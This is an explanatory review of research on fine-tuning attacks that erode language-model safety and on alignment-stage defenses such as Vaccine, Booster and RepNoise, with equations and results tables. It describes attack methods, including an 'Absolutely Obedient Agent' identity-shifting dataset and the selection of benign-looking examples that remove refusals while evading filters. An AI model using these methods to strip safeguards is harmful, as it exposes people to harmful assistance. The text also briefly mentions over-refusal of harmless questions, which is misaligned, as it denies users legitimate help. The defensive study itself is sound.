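# Do defenses against harmful fine-tuning also prevent the safety loss caused by benign fine-tuning?

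## What does it mean for a defense to work on both harmful and ordinary training data?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a smaller dataset, usually to make it better at one job, such as answering a bank's customers or solving school math problems. OpenAI and other developers sell fine-tuning as a service, and anyone who downloads a model with public weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can do it without the developer's permission. Fine-tuning can also cause safety erosion, which is a rise in the model's compliance with harmful requests. For example, a model that refused to help with a fraud scheme before fine-tuning will sometimes help with it afterwards, even when the new data contained nothing about fraud or any other harm.

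Fine-tuning on either harmful or benign data can make a model less safe. Harmful data consists of examples in which the model complies with harmful requests. Benign data has no harmful content and nobody assembled it to weaken safety. Examples include general instruction sets such as Alpaca and Dolly, and the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) listed 27 defenses against harmful fine-tuning. A customer who fine-tunes a model on math problems has reason to ask whether any of these defenses also prevents safety loss from benign data.

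### How refusals arise and how fine-tuning weakens them

After pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, a model can continue almost any kind of text found on the web, including harmful text, and does not reliably refuse requests. Developers then train it to refuse harmful ones. In the simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, they collect harmful requests, write a refusal for each, and adjust the weights until the refusal becomes the likely answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers, and developers train a second model to predict those choices, then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same comparisons without the second model. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes RLHF and DPO as typical of what providers do before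 release. All of these methods change which answer the model gives, but they aren't designed to delete what it knows about fraud or explosives.

Later fine-tuning moves the same weights for another purpose. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the standard objective as

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

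Here θ stands for the weights of the safety-trained model and Δθ for the change to them. Each of the m examples has a system prompt s (standing instructions from whoever operates the model), a user message u and a desired answer a. Training lowers the sum by making the desired answers more probable. If the data is benign, no term in the sum concerns harmful requests, so nothing in the objective preserves the model's refusals.

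*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats the loss of safety as catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses a first task as it learns a second. As the model's error on the user's data falls, its error on the old safety data rises. Qi, Zeng and colleagues had also suggested forgetting, along with a tension between being helpful and being harmless. Alssum and colleagues argue that harmful data also directly contradicts the safety training, because it teaches the model to give harmful answers to harmful requests. That difference is a reason to suspect that a defense against one kind of data might fail against the other, but it doesn't establish that it would.

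### The 2023 experiments

The comparison between kinds of data goes back to Qi, Zeng and colleagues, who fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its paid interface and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat directly. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 from each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5, and their harmfulness rate is the share of answers graded 5.

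The explicitly harmful data came from red-teaming dialogues (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior) that Anthropic had published. The team used 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer. The identity-shifting data consisted of ten hand-written conversations in which the model takes the name "Absolutely Obedient Agent" and begins its answers to harmless requests with a set statement of obedience. The conversations contain no toxic words, and none of the moderation tools the team tried flagged them. The benign data was Alpaca, Dolly and, for Llama only, LLaVA-Instruct, a set of instructions about images.

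| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate | Llama-2-7b-Chat, harmfulness rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 explicitly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 explicitly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples, 10 passes | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

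The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. Benign data did much less damage, but a company still would not want to offer customers a model that fully answers one in six, or one in three, harmful requests.

The gap between the rows is a poor measure of how much worse harmful data is, because the training settings also differed. For Llama, the explicitly harmful runs made five passes through the data, with a batch size of 10 and a learning rate (which scales the size of each weight change) of 5×10⁻⁵. The benign runs made one pass, with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵. Fine-tuning on Alpaca with the higher learning rate and smaller batches generally eroded safety more, but extra passes through the data did not reliably increase the erosion.

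Work from 2026 still finds that benign fine-tuning weakens safety in newer models, but the size of the effect varies widely. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on 100 benign examples raised compliance with harmful requests to as high as 85.7%. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports up to 87.12% in models that take sound as input, after selecting the benign recordings most likely to do damage. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, also concludes that purely benign samples can compromise safety-trained models. However, in *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found almost no effect from ordinary data. On a scale of 1 to 5, the mean harmfulness of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 1.01 before fine-tuning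 on 100 Alpaca examples and 1.00 after. They produced large effects only after rewriting the benign questions so that the model at first tended to refuse them.

The choice of examples explains part of this spread, so knowing that a dataset is benign is a weak guide to how much safety a model loses when fine-tuned on it. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random Alpaca examples, and the model then complied with 13.0% of harmful requests. It complied with 71.0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their similarity to harmful ones, slightly more than the 65.8% after fine-tuning on 100 explicitly harmful examples.

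### Measuring the mixture and the damage

Many experiments mix harmful and ordinary data. The poison ratio, p, is the fraction of the fine-tuning dataset that is harmful, so p = 0 means fully benign and p = 0.1 means one harmful example in ten. Passing a test at p = 0.1 doesn't show that a defense would help at p = 0, because the ordinary nine-tenths of the data may have done no damage for the defense to prevent. For example, Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on SST2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative, hardly changed their model's harmfulness, while purely harmful data raised it steeply.

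The usual measure of damage is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful test requests that a model answers. Researchers use this name even when nobody is attacking the model. The ASR depends on how evaluators decide what counts as an answer. Some search the text for phrases like "I cannot" and count any response without one as a success, while others use a second language model as a judge. He et al. used both methods on the same fine-tuned models. After fine-tuning on 100 explicitly harmful examples, the ASR was 95.3% by phrase search and 65.8% by the model judge.

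Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed a stricter score for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its refusals. A judge model decides whether the answer is a refusal (1 or 0) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each on a five-point scale that the formula then converts to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

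Under StrongREJECT, refusals and fluent nonsense both score 0. Other answers score the average of their specificity and convincingness, so an answer with 0.5 for specificity and 1 for convincingness scores 0.75. Compared with human ratings of 1,361 answers on the same 0-to-1 scale, the StrongREJECT judge overstated harm by 0.012 on average, while matching refusal phrases overstated it by 0.484. The choice of scoring method matters for defenses because fine-tuning can also damage a model's general ability. If a defended model babbles in reply to harmful requests, phrase-matching counts the defense as a failure, while StrongREJECT counts it as close to a success.

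### Where a defense can act

An alignment-stage defense changes the safety training, before the developer releases the model or lets anyone fine-tune it. A fine-tuning-stage defense changes the later training procedure, for instance by mixing refusals into the user's data, penalizing movement away from the original model, or filtering the dataset. A post-fine-tuning defense repairs the finished model, for instance by zeroing the weights that seem to cause harmful behavior. Only whoever runs the fine-tuning can apply the last two types. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that the developer of a model with public weights can therefore defend it only at the alignment stage.

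Before fine-tuning, the developer has to guess what data will come. Huang and colleagues see two ways to design a defense at this stage. One is to make the safety training harder to disturb. The other is to remove harmful knowledge from the model, or weaken its influence, using a stock of harmful examples kept for the purpose. The second approach assumes that the fine-tuning data will resemble those examples. It has no obvious use against a file of mathematics problems, but it might still help, and only tests on benign data can show whether it does.

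### Accidents and adversaries

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, distinguish two problems that a durable safeguard might solve. The average-case safety problem is that an ordinary user may remove the safeguards by accident and deploy a less safe model. The worst-case security problem is to stop any adversary from removing them on purpose. They took the distinction from a framework by Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, who tie it to two kinds of mathematical objective. Preventing accidents means minimizing an expected loss, and security means minimizing the greatest loss that an adversary can cause. If H(D) is a model's harmfulness after fine-tuning run D, a defender wants to keep low

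$$\mathbb{E}_{D \sim \text{ordinary use}}\,[H(D)] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_{D \in \mathcal{A}} H(D)$$

where 𝒜 is the set of runs open to an attacker.

A defense can protect ordinary users well and still be worthless against an attacker, because a low average failure rate doesn't rule out a high worst-case rate. Qi, Huang and colleagues give the example of a failure that happens by accident one time in a million, but that an attacker who controls the conditions that cause it can trigger every time.

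The converse would hold if 𝒜 contained every possible run, including ordinary ones, because a low maximum would then guarantee a low average. But no test covers such a set. Evaluators try some harmful datasets at some learning rates, and a good result applies only to those conditions. Qi, Wei and colleagues compare such results to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating does not measure resistance to fire.

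Harmful data also doesn't always come from users with harmful intent, and attackers don't always need harmful data. Huang and colleagues describe users who unintentionally upload harmful examples because they collected their data carelessly. An attacker could also use He and colleagues' method to pick damaging examples out of a benign dataset, and a content filter would find little to remove. A test on benign data therefore represents the average case only if its examples and training settings resemble those of ordinary users.

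### The share of erosion prevented

Because harmful data usually does more damage, the final ASR of a defended model is a misleading way to compare its performance on the two kinds of data. A fairer measure sets the defended model's rise in harmfulness against the undefended model's rise under the same fine-tuning:

$$\text{share prevented} = 1 - \frac{H^{\text{defended}}_{\text{after}} - H^{\text{defended}}_{\text{before}}}{H^{\text{undefended}}_{\text{after}} - H^{\text{undefended}}_{\text{before}}}$$

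In a hypothetical example, an undefended model's attack success rate (ASR) rises from 5% to 85% after harmful fine-tuning and from 5% to 25% after benign fine-tuning. With a defense, it rises from 5% to 25% after harmful fine-tuning and from 5% to 20% after benign fine-tuning. The defended model's final ASR is lower after benign fine-tuning, but the defense prevents a larger share of the increase after harmful fine-tuning, 75% (1 − 20/80) compared with 25% (1 − 15/20). A share of 100% means that safety did not erode, zero means that the defense did not help, and a negative share means that the defended model eroded more than the undefended one.

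Real results can show the same pattern. Qi, Zeng and colleagues added safety examples (harmful requests paired with refusals) to the fine-tuning data of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding 100 of them to 100 harmful examples lowered the harmfulness rate after fine-tuning from 91.8% to 23.0%, preventing about 76% of the safety loss. With Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, adding 250, 500 and 1,000 safety examples lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1%, respectively. The best of these results prevented about 46% of the loss. This is weak evidence that the defense works better on harmful data, because Alpaca has tens of thousands of examples and the safety examples made up a far smaller share of the mixture.

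The measure has three weaknesses. When fine-tuning barely erodes the undefended model's safety, as in Wang and colleagues' Alpaca run, the denominator is close to zero and the share is meaningless. The share also depends on the scoring method, so figures from a phrase search cannot be compared with figures from StrongREJECT. Finally, it ignores usefulness. A defense that stops the model from learning anything would prevent all erosion, so Huang and colleagues also require accuracy on the user's task to stay about the same.

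### Four possible outcomes

A defense may prevent a substantial share of the safety loss from both kinds of data. A company that sells fine-tuning would want this because it receives both kinds and cannot perfectly tell them apart. One moderation model that Huang and colleagues tested missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones.

A defense may help only on harmful data. A filter for harmful examples is the clearest case. It can remove most of them from a poisoned dataset, but it has nothing useful to remove from a clean one, so fine-tuning on the clean data erodes the model's safety as much as it would without the filter.

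A defense may help only on benign data. Cautious default training settings could be one example. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Alpaca, safety eroded less with low learning rates and large batches, but an attacker who holds the weights can change those settings.

A defense may also help with neither harmful nor ordinary training data, even if its first results are good. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined two published defenses against harmful fine-tuning and found that small changes to the test conditions could make both much less effective.

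## Does alignment trained to withstand perturbation also hold under ordinary data?

Vaccine, Targeted Vaccine and Booster are alignment-stage defenses, so a developer applies them once, before knowing what data users will bring. All three simulate some of the disturbance that fine-tuning causes and train the model to stay safe despite it. They were tuned against datasets that contain harmful examples, but the papers also include runs with none (a poison ratio of zero). In most of those runs, the benign data did too little damage to show whether the defense helps. In the one comparison where harmfulness was high after benign fine-tuning, Booster did much better than Vaccine. Their designs would suggest the opposite, since only Booster uses harmful answers in its training.

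### Harmful embedding drift

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces lists of numbers, called hidden embeddings, and passes them to the next. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the same request produces different embeddings afterwards.

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, measured this change in Llama2-7B, a pretrained model from Meta. They gave it supervised safety training on harmful requests paired with safe answers, then fine-tuned it on SST2, the film-review dataset, mixed with varying shares of harmful examples. For the safety examples, they compared the outputs of the attention layers (the parts of the model that relate words to one another) before and after fine-tuning, and took the length of the difference.

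The difference grew with the poison ratio. So did the model's loss on the safety examples, which measures how improbable the model finds the safe answers. Huang and colleagues named the effect harmful embedding drift and conjectured that it causes the loss of safety. Their algebra is short. A layer that multiplies its input x by weights W outputs Wx, and if fine-tuning adds ΔW to the weights, the output becomes

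$$(W+\Delta W)x = Wx + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon = \Delta W x$$

This mechanism does not depend on whether harmful examples produced the weight change ΔW. Benign fine-tuning also changes the weights, so it also causes some drift, and the mechanism is broader than its name suggests. The evidence that drift causes the damage is correlational. Drift and safety loss rise together across poison ratios, and they rise at roughly the same point within a single training run.

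### How Vaccine trains against drift

If drift is the problem, a developer can add artificial drift during safety training and teach the model to give the safe answer anyway. Vaccine uses the worst drift of a given size:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(x_i,y_i;\,w,\epsilon)$$

Each x is a harmful request and each y is a safe answer. The vector ε contains one perturbation for each layer, so layer l outputs its usual embedding plus ε_l, and ρ is the maximum length of the whole vector. The inner problem finds the perturbation that makes the safe answers least likely, and the outer problem finds weights that keep those answers likely under that perturbation.

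Solving the inner problem exactly would take too long, so Huang and colleagues replace the loss with a linear approximation around the unperturbed embeddings. A linear function on a ball is largest in the direction of its gradient, which gives a closed form:

$$\epsilon_l^{*} = \rho\,\frac{\nabla_{e_l}\mathcal{L}}{\left\|\left(\nabla_{e_1}\mathcal{L},\dots,\nabla_{e_L}\mathcal{L}\right)\right\|}$$

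Here e_l is the embedding at layer l, and the denominator is the length of the gradients of all L layers joined together. Layers whose embeddings matter more to the loss therefore get a larger share of the perturbation. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Run a batch of safety examples through the model, then run backward to get the gradient of the loss with respect to every embedding.
2. Compute ε* from the formula.
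3. Run the same batch again with ε* added at every layer, run backward to get the gradient with respect to the weights, and update the weights.

The second pass roughly doubles the time per step, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds for Llama2-7B. Looking for a new perturbation only every 100 steps removed nearly all of the extra time and raised harmfulness by 0.6 percentage points.

The direction of the perturbation matters as well as its size. With random noise at one setting, 56.0% of answers to harmful requests were unsafe and accuracy on SST2 was 73.8%. With a gradient-based perturbation, 49.0% of answers were unsafe and accuracy was 93.6%. Larger perturbations protect more but reduce accuracy. Raising the perturbation size ρ from 0.01 to 10 lowered the unsafe share from 54.4% to 44.2% and accuracy from 94.4% to 89.0%.

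### Targeted Vaccine perturbs only some layers

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Vaccine*, tested whether every layer needs to be perturbed by starting with the first few layers of Llama2-7B and gradually adding more. Protection was best at around 20 layers, with 14.6% of answers unsafe after poisoned fine-tuning. Perturbing all 32 layers raised that to 23.75%, so including the last ten or so weakened protection.

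To choose layers without trying every combination, they run a batch of harmful requests with harmful answers through the model and measure the gradient at each layer. Layer l then gets the sampling probability

$$p_l = \frac{s_l}{\sum_{k} s_k}, \qquad s_l = \left\|\nabla_{e_l}\mathcal{L}(x_{\text{harm}}, y_{\text{harm}})\right\|$$

At each step, Targeted Vaccine samples a few layers (eight by default), applies Vaccine's perturbation to them, and freezes the rest. It recomputes the sampling probabilities at intervals. Freezing layers cuts peak memory from 34.25 to 23.45 gigabytes, which fits on a consumer graphics card. The method uses harmful data (200 examples by default) only to decide which layers to perturb, and still computes the perturbation itself from safety examples.

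### Booster penalizes the effect of a simulated attack

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, located the trouble in what they call harmful perturbation, a training step along the gradient of harmful data. Each such step makes harmful answers more likely. Booster simulates one during safety training and penalizes the result:

$$\min_{w}\ f(w)+\lambda\left[h(w)-h\!\left(w-\alpha\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}\right)\right]$$

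Here f is the loss on safety examples and h is the loss on harmful ones, so a low h means the model readily gives harmful answers. The bracket measures how far one attack step of length α would lower h, and λ is the penalty's weight. Vaccine disturbs embeddings and trains the disturbed model to give safe answers, whereas Booster disturbs weights and uses the disturbance only to penalize how fast the model would learn harmful answers.

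An exact gradient of the penalty would need second derivatives, which are very expensive for a large model. Huang and colleagues treat that part as constant, which leaves the update

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\left(\nabla f(w)+\lambda\left[\nabla h(w)-\nabla h\!\left(w-\alpha\tfrac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}\right)\right]\right)$$

where η is the learning rate. One step takes three forward and backward passes: one on safety data, one on harmful data, and one on the same harmful data after the simulated attack. Booster needs few harmful examples. With 50 of them the fine-tuned model gave unsafe answers to 5.1% of harmful requests, but with 20 the defense failed and the figure was 54.0%.

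### What the designs predict for benign data

Vaccine's inner problem covers every disturbance up to size ρ, whatever its cause, so Vaccine should also help against drift from benign data. It would perhaps help more than it does against harmful data, because drift was smaller at low poison ratios and so more likely to stay within ρ. However, the closed-form solution to the inner problem relies on a linear approximation, and the researchers pick ρ by trying several values, so real drift may exceed ρ.

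Booster computes its penalty from harmful answers, so any protection against benign data would be a by-product. For a small α, the bracket is approximately α‖∇h(w)‖, so Booster pushes the model toward weights where the harmful loss is flat. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by a small amount d, the harmful loss changes by about ∇h(w)·d, which cannot exceed ‖∇h(w)‖‖d‖ in size. Flatness therefore limits how much any small change in the weights can alter the harmful loss, including a change caused by benign data.

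But benign data may not erode safety by lowering the harmful loss. Huang and colleagues found that training on pure SST2 slightly raised it, so there was no decrease for Booster's penalty to prevent. Booster also protects refusals no more than ordinary safety training does. In one comparison, plain safety training raised the harmful loss from about 1.6 to 3.9, while Booster left it at 1.7. If benign fine-tuning weakened refusals, the Booster model might therefore be more likely to produce harmful answers than the plainly trained one.

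### Zero-poison runs with almost no damage

All of these papers report a harmful score, an attack success rate defined as the percentage of answers to harmful requests that a moderation model classes as unsafe. The table adds figures from tests on GSM8K math problems in *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a successor to Booster. The model in every row is Llama2-7B, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples using small trainable adapters (LoRA) instead of full retraining.

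The last column compares each defense with plain safety training at a poison ratio of 0.2. The baseline is each model's score at a poison ratio of zero, so the column shows what share of the harm added by the harmful examples each defense prevented.

| Experiment | Safety training | p = 0 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | Share of added harm prevented, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, *Vaccine*, SST2 | Plain | 48.60 | 52.60 | 55.20 | 60.00 | |
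| | Vaccine | 42.40 | 42.80 | 48.20 | 56.60 | −25% |
| Liu and colleagues, SST2 | Plain | 1.00 | 14.37 | 30.94 | 71.89 | |
| | Vaccine | 1.20 | 9.18 | 23.75 | 45.71 | 37% |
| | Targeted Vaccine | 0.80 | 4.39 | 14.97 | 30.34 | 58% |
| Huang and colleagues, *Booster*, SST2 | Plain | 1.30 | 21.90 | 33.70 | 61.70 | |
| | Vaccine | 1.30 | 12.10 | 28.30 | 55.20 | 11% |
| | Booster | 1.90 | 4.80 | 8.30 | 25.50 | 61% |
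| Nguyen and colleagues, *Antibody*, GSM8K | Plain | 2.05 | 10.68 | 15.59 | 23.94 | |
| | Vaccine | 1.29 | 7.15 | 13.07 | 23.60 | −2% |
| | Booster | 1.38 | 1.76 | 2.91 | 9.06 | 65% |
| | Antibody | 0.95 | 1.14 | 0.95 | 1.24 | 99% |

In the lower three experiments, plain safety training left a harmful score of about 1 or 2 after benign fine-tuning. The score can't have started below zero, so the benign data raised it by at most two percentage points, which is the most any defense could have prevented. The differences between methods are also tiny. Booster scored 1.90 and plain training 1.30, a difference of six answers out of 1,000. On GSM8K, Vaccine and Booster scored about 0.7 points below plain training, or roughly five answers out of 699. These results aren't evidence for or against either defense on benign data.

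Benign data did no damage in the Vaccine experiment either, although the harmful scores there were high. The Vaccine-trained model scored 43.80 before fine-tuning and 42.40 after fine-tuning on clean SST2. Vaccine's advantage of about six points over plain training at zero poison therefore does not show that it stopped erosion, since it may have produced a safer model to begin with. The advantage grew to about ten points at a poison ratio of 0.05 and shrank to 3.4 at 0.2, where harmful examples had raised the Vaccine model's score more than the plain model's.

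Huang and colleagues argued from this that the effect of benign fine-tuning on safety depends on the model and the dataset. Qi, Zeng and colleagues had reported in 2023 that benign fine-tuning degraded safety in every case they tested, but Huang and colleagues disputed that as a general claim.

SST2 is poorly suited to answering this question, though, because every answer in it is a single word. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on clean SST2 without any safety training, its harmful score fell from 72.6 to about 34. The model had not become safer. When asked how to make counterfeit money, it replied "counterfeit", which the classifier counted as harmless. Fine-tuning on one-word answers can therefore hide a loss of safety by damaging the model's ability to answer. The effect varies with the setup, and Liu and colleagues found much less of it. Their model without safety training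 scored 70.66 after fine-tuning on clean SST2.

Excessive refusal could also explain the low scores. In the Booster experiments, the plain safety-trained model reached only 81.5% accuracy on SST2 after clean fine-tuning, compared with 92.9% for Booster. Huang and colleagues suspect that the plain training had overfitted, so the model refused even harmless questions. Such a model would have to change a lot before it answered harmful ones, and fine-tuning on 1,000 film-review sentences at a low learning rate may not change it enough.

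The evidence is much clearer for harmful data. The Booster paper also reports Gemma2-9B's harmful scores before fine-tuning, which are needed to calculate how much erosion each defense prevented. On SST2 with a poison ratio of 0.1, the harmful score rose from 1.5 to 64.3 with plain training, from 0.6 to 45.0 with Vaccine, and from 0.7 to 11.2 with Booster. Vaccine therefore prevented 29% of the erosion and Booster 83%.

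### A comparison with a high score at zero poison

Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, ran a harsher test. They updated all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model instead of training adapters, and used a learning rate three times as high as in the Booster experiments. They again fine-tuned on 1,000 SST2 examples. After this benign fine-tuning, the model with plain safety training gave unsafe answers to 23% of harmful requests.

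They compared Vaccine and Booster with their own method, VAA. It builds on the observation that fine-tuning makes a model forget some safety examples much more readily than others. VAA first runs a trial fine-tuning on Alpaca with 10% harmful data mixed in, and uses the results to sort the safety examples into a vulnerable and an invulnerable group. During the real safety training, a sampler learns to pick whichever group the model currently handles worse. The algorithm then shifts the weights in the direction that most increases the loss on that group, and trains the model to keep the loss low despite the shift. Like Vaccine, VAA computes its perturbation from safety data, though it uses harmful data to sort the examples.

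The share of erosion prevented depends on each model's score before fine-tuning. The last two columns assume that every model started at zero.

| Safety training | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | Share prevented, p = 0 | Share prevented, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23.11 | 32.87 | 38.84 | | |
| Vaccine | 21.31 | 27.69 | 36.65 | 8% | 16% |
| Booster | 14.54 | 25.90 | 30.28 | 37% | 21% |
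| VAA | 12.35 | 20.00 | 25.30 | 47% | 39% |

If all the models instead started at 5, the shares at zero poison would be 10%, 47% and 59%. The ranking is the same for any common starting score, and Booster prevents a larger share on benign data than on mixed data in every case.

Vaccine lowered the score by 1.8 points with no poisoned data and by 5.2 at a poison ratio of 0.1. This counts against its prediction, because a defense against drift from any source should help on benign data at least as much as on harmful data. Booster lowered the score by 8.6 points at zero, 7.0 at 0.1 and 8.6 at 0.2. Its reduction was at least as large without harmful examples as with them, which is strange for a defense whose penalty simulates a harmful step.

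The flat harmful loss may explain Booster's constant lead by limiting what benign training could do, as the bound above allows. Or the Booster model may have started about eight points safer and then lost safety as fast as the plain one. The Gemma2-9B scores make such a large initial gap less likely, since Booster and plain training differed there by under one point before fine-tuning, but those scores come from a different model and training method. I would not rely much on either explanation without starting scores for the same models.

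VAA's result fits the idea that perturbation computed from safety data can protect against benign drift, and Chen and colleagues conclude that their method also reduces the forgetting that benign fine-tuning causes. But much of the gain seems to come from training more on the safety examples that a model forgets first, rather than from perturbation. At a poison ratio of 0.1, VAA scored 26.4 without the sorting into groups, close to Vaccine's 27.7, and 20.0 with it.

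The SST2 results are also weak evidence about other tasks. When a tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful and the rest came from GSM8K, Booster had a harmfulness score of 41.0, against 41.6 for plain training. With AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the scores were 40.2 and 30.5, so the defended model was more harmful than the undefended one. These runs don't separate the effect of the benign data from that of the harmful data.

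Poor settings could account for some of these failures. Li and colleagues note in their survey that Vaccine and Booster can fail without careful tuning. In Booster's experiments, increasing the step size α from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the harmful score from 8.3 to 72.4, far above the 31.8 with no simulated step. Settings that work for adapters may also not work for full retraining.

### Successors in 2026

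Later designs mostly build on Booster's approach. Antibody keeps the simulated harmful step but adjusts the penalty's weight during training. The penalty switches off when an ordinary safety update already flattens the harmful loss enough. Otherwise, the algorithm adds just enough penalty to reach a set rate of progress. Another term trains the model to keep refusing after the simulated attack. In slides for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Nguyen and colleagues describe the aim as a model that needs more training steps to become harmful.

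Antibody has the lowest scores among the GSM8K rows of the table above, at 0.95 with no poison and 1.24 at a ratio of 0.2. These scores reflect more than the alignment stage, because Antibody also changes fine-tuning by giving less weight to examples that the model is more likely to refuse than answer. At a ratio of 0.2, the adaptive penalty alone lowered the harmful score from 23.94 to 13.02, a smaller reduction than Booster's in the same setup. Adding the reweighting lowered it to 4.44, and adding the refusal term lowered it to 1.24. With no poison, the plain model had at most 2.05 points of erosion to prevent, so even a perfect score would have been weak evidence of protection.

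The theory behind Antibody also largely assumes that benign fine-tuning doesn't harm safety. Nguyen and colleagues work out how a training step on benign examples changes the loss on a harmful request. The change depends on how similarly the model's outputs on the benign examples and the harmful request respond to a change in the weights. They assume that harmful requests are unlike the user's data, so the step leaves the loss on those requests unchanged and preserves safety. This may be nearly true for math problems, but it is false for the Alpaca examples that He and colleagues chose for their similarity to harmful ones. A fair test of Antibody on benign data would use examples like these.

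Researchers have also combined the two older methods, since Vaccine perturbs embeddings and Booster perturbs weights. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) compares such a hybrid with each method alone after poisoned fine-tuning. The hybrid had the lowest moderation score for harmful content, at 0.315, compared with 0.401 for Booster and 0.411 for Vaccine. But it explicitly refused only 20% of harmful requests, compared with 50% for Booster and 30% for Vaccine. The ranking of these defenses can therefore depend on the measure, and all the zero-poison comparisons above rely on a moderation classifier.

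BECON, the newest design in this line, still targets harmful data. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, keep a one-step penalty much like Booster's and add a term that makes the loss on harmful data curve steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others, which tends to slow training. They compute both terms from harmful examples. They also want the released model to remain able to learn from benign data, but neither term directly preserves its refusals during benign fine-tuning.

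## Does scrambling a model's representations of harmful text help against ordinary data?

Vaccine and Booster are meant to make a model's harmful knowledge harder to bring out, but they leave it in place. Representation Noising (RepNoise), which Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) designed for models with public weights, is meant to remove that knowledge. It did very well in their main tests on harmful data. But after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a benign dataset, the defended model lost more safety than the undefended one.

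### Removing information from every layer

Earlier studies had found that safety training mostly suppresses harmful capabilities without erasing them, which would explain why a little fine-tuning brings them back. Rosati and colleagues describe the problem in terms of information. A model turns a text X into activations Z (the numbers that its layers produce) and uses them to predict an output Y. The mutual information I(X;Z) measures how much the activations reveal about the text. The output depends on the text only through the activations, so

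$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;Z)$$

If the activations for harmful text contained no information about that text, the model could not use them to continue it. Rosati and colleagues also argue that removing this information makes a training run less likely to reach weights with a low loss on harmful data. Their derivation drops several terms from the theory it builds on and assumes that training follows the gradient of the harmful loss, as an attacker's training does. Fine-tuning on Alpaca follows a different gradient, so the argument doesn't cover it.

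RepNoise needs paired examples: a harmful question with a harmful answer, and the same question with a safe answer, such as a refusal. The combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The stability term is the ordinary prediction loss on the safe answers, and keeping it low preserves harmless behavior. The ascent term is the prediction loss on the harmful answers. It has a minus sign, so training raises this loss and makes those answers less likely. In practice, Rosati and colleagues use the logarithm of this loss, because the raw value can grow large enough to outweigh the other terms. α is the weight of the noise term, and β is the weight of the ascent term.

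The noise term measures how far the activations for harmful answers are from random Gaussian noise. Rosati and colleagues compute it with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two distributions using only samples from each. In its basic form,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] + \mathbb{E}[k(g,g')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z,g)]$$

where z and z′ are activations for harmful answers, g and g′ are draws of noise, and k is a similarity score that is high for nearby points and low for distant ones. If the activations have the same distribution as the noise, the three averages cancel and the discrepancy is zero.

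Training applies the noise and ascent terms at every layer. The ascent term feeds each layer's activations directly into the model's final word-predicting step and raises the resulting loss. Raising the loss only at the output mostly changes the last layers, which an attacker can quickly undo. The early layers mattered most. When Rosati and colleagues froze the first ten of the model's 32 layers during the defense, the model had no resistance to later attacks.

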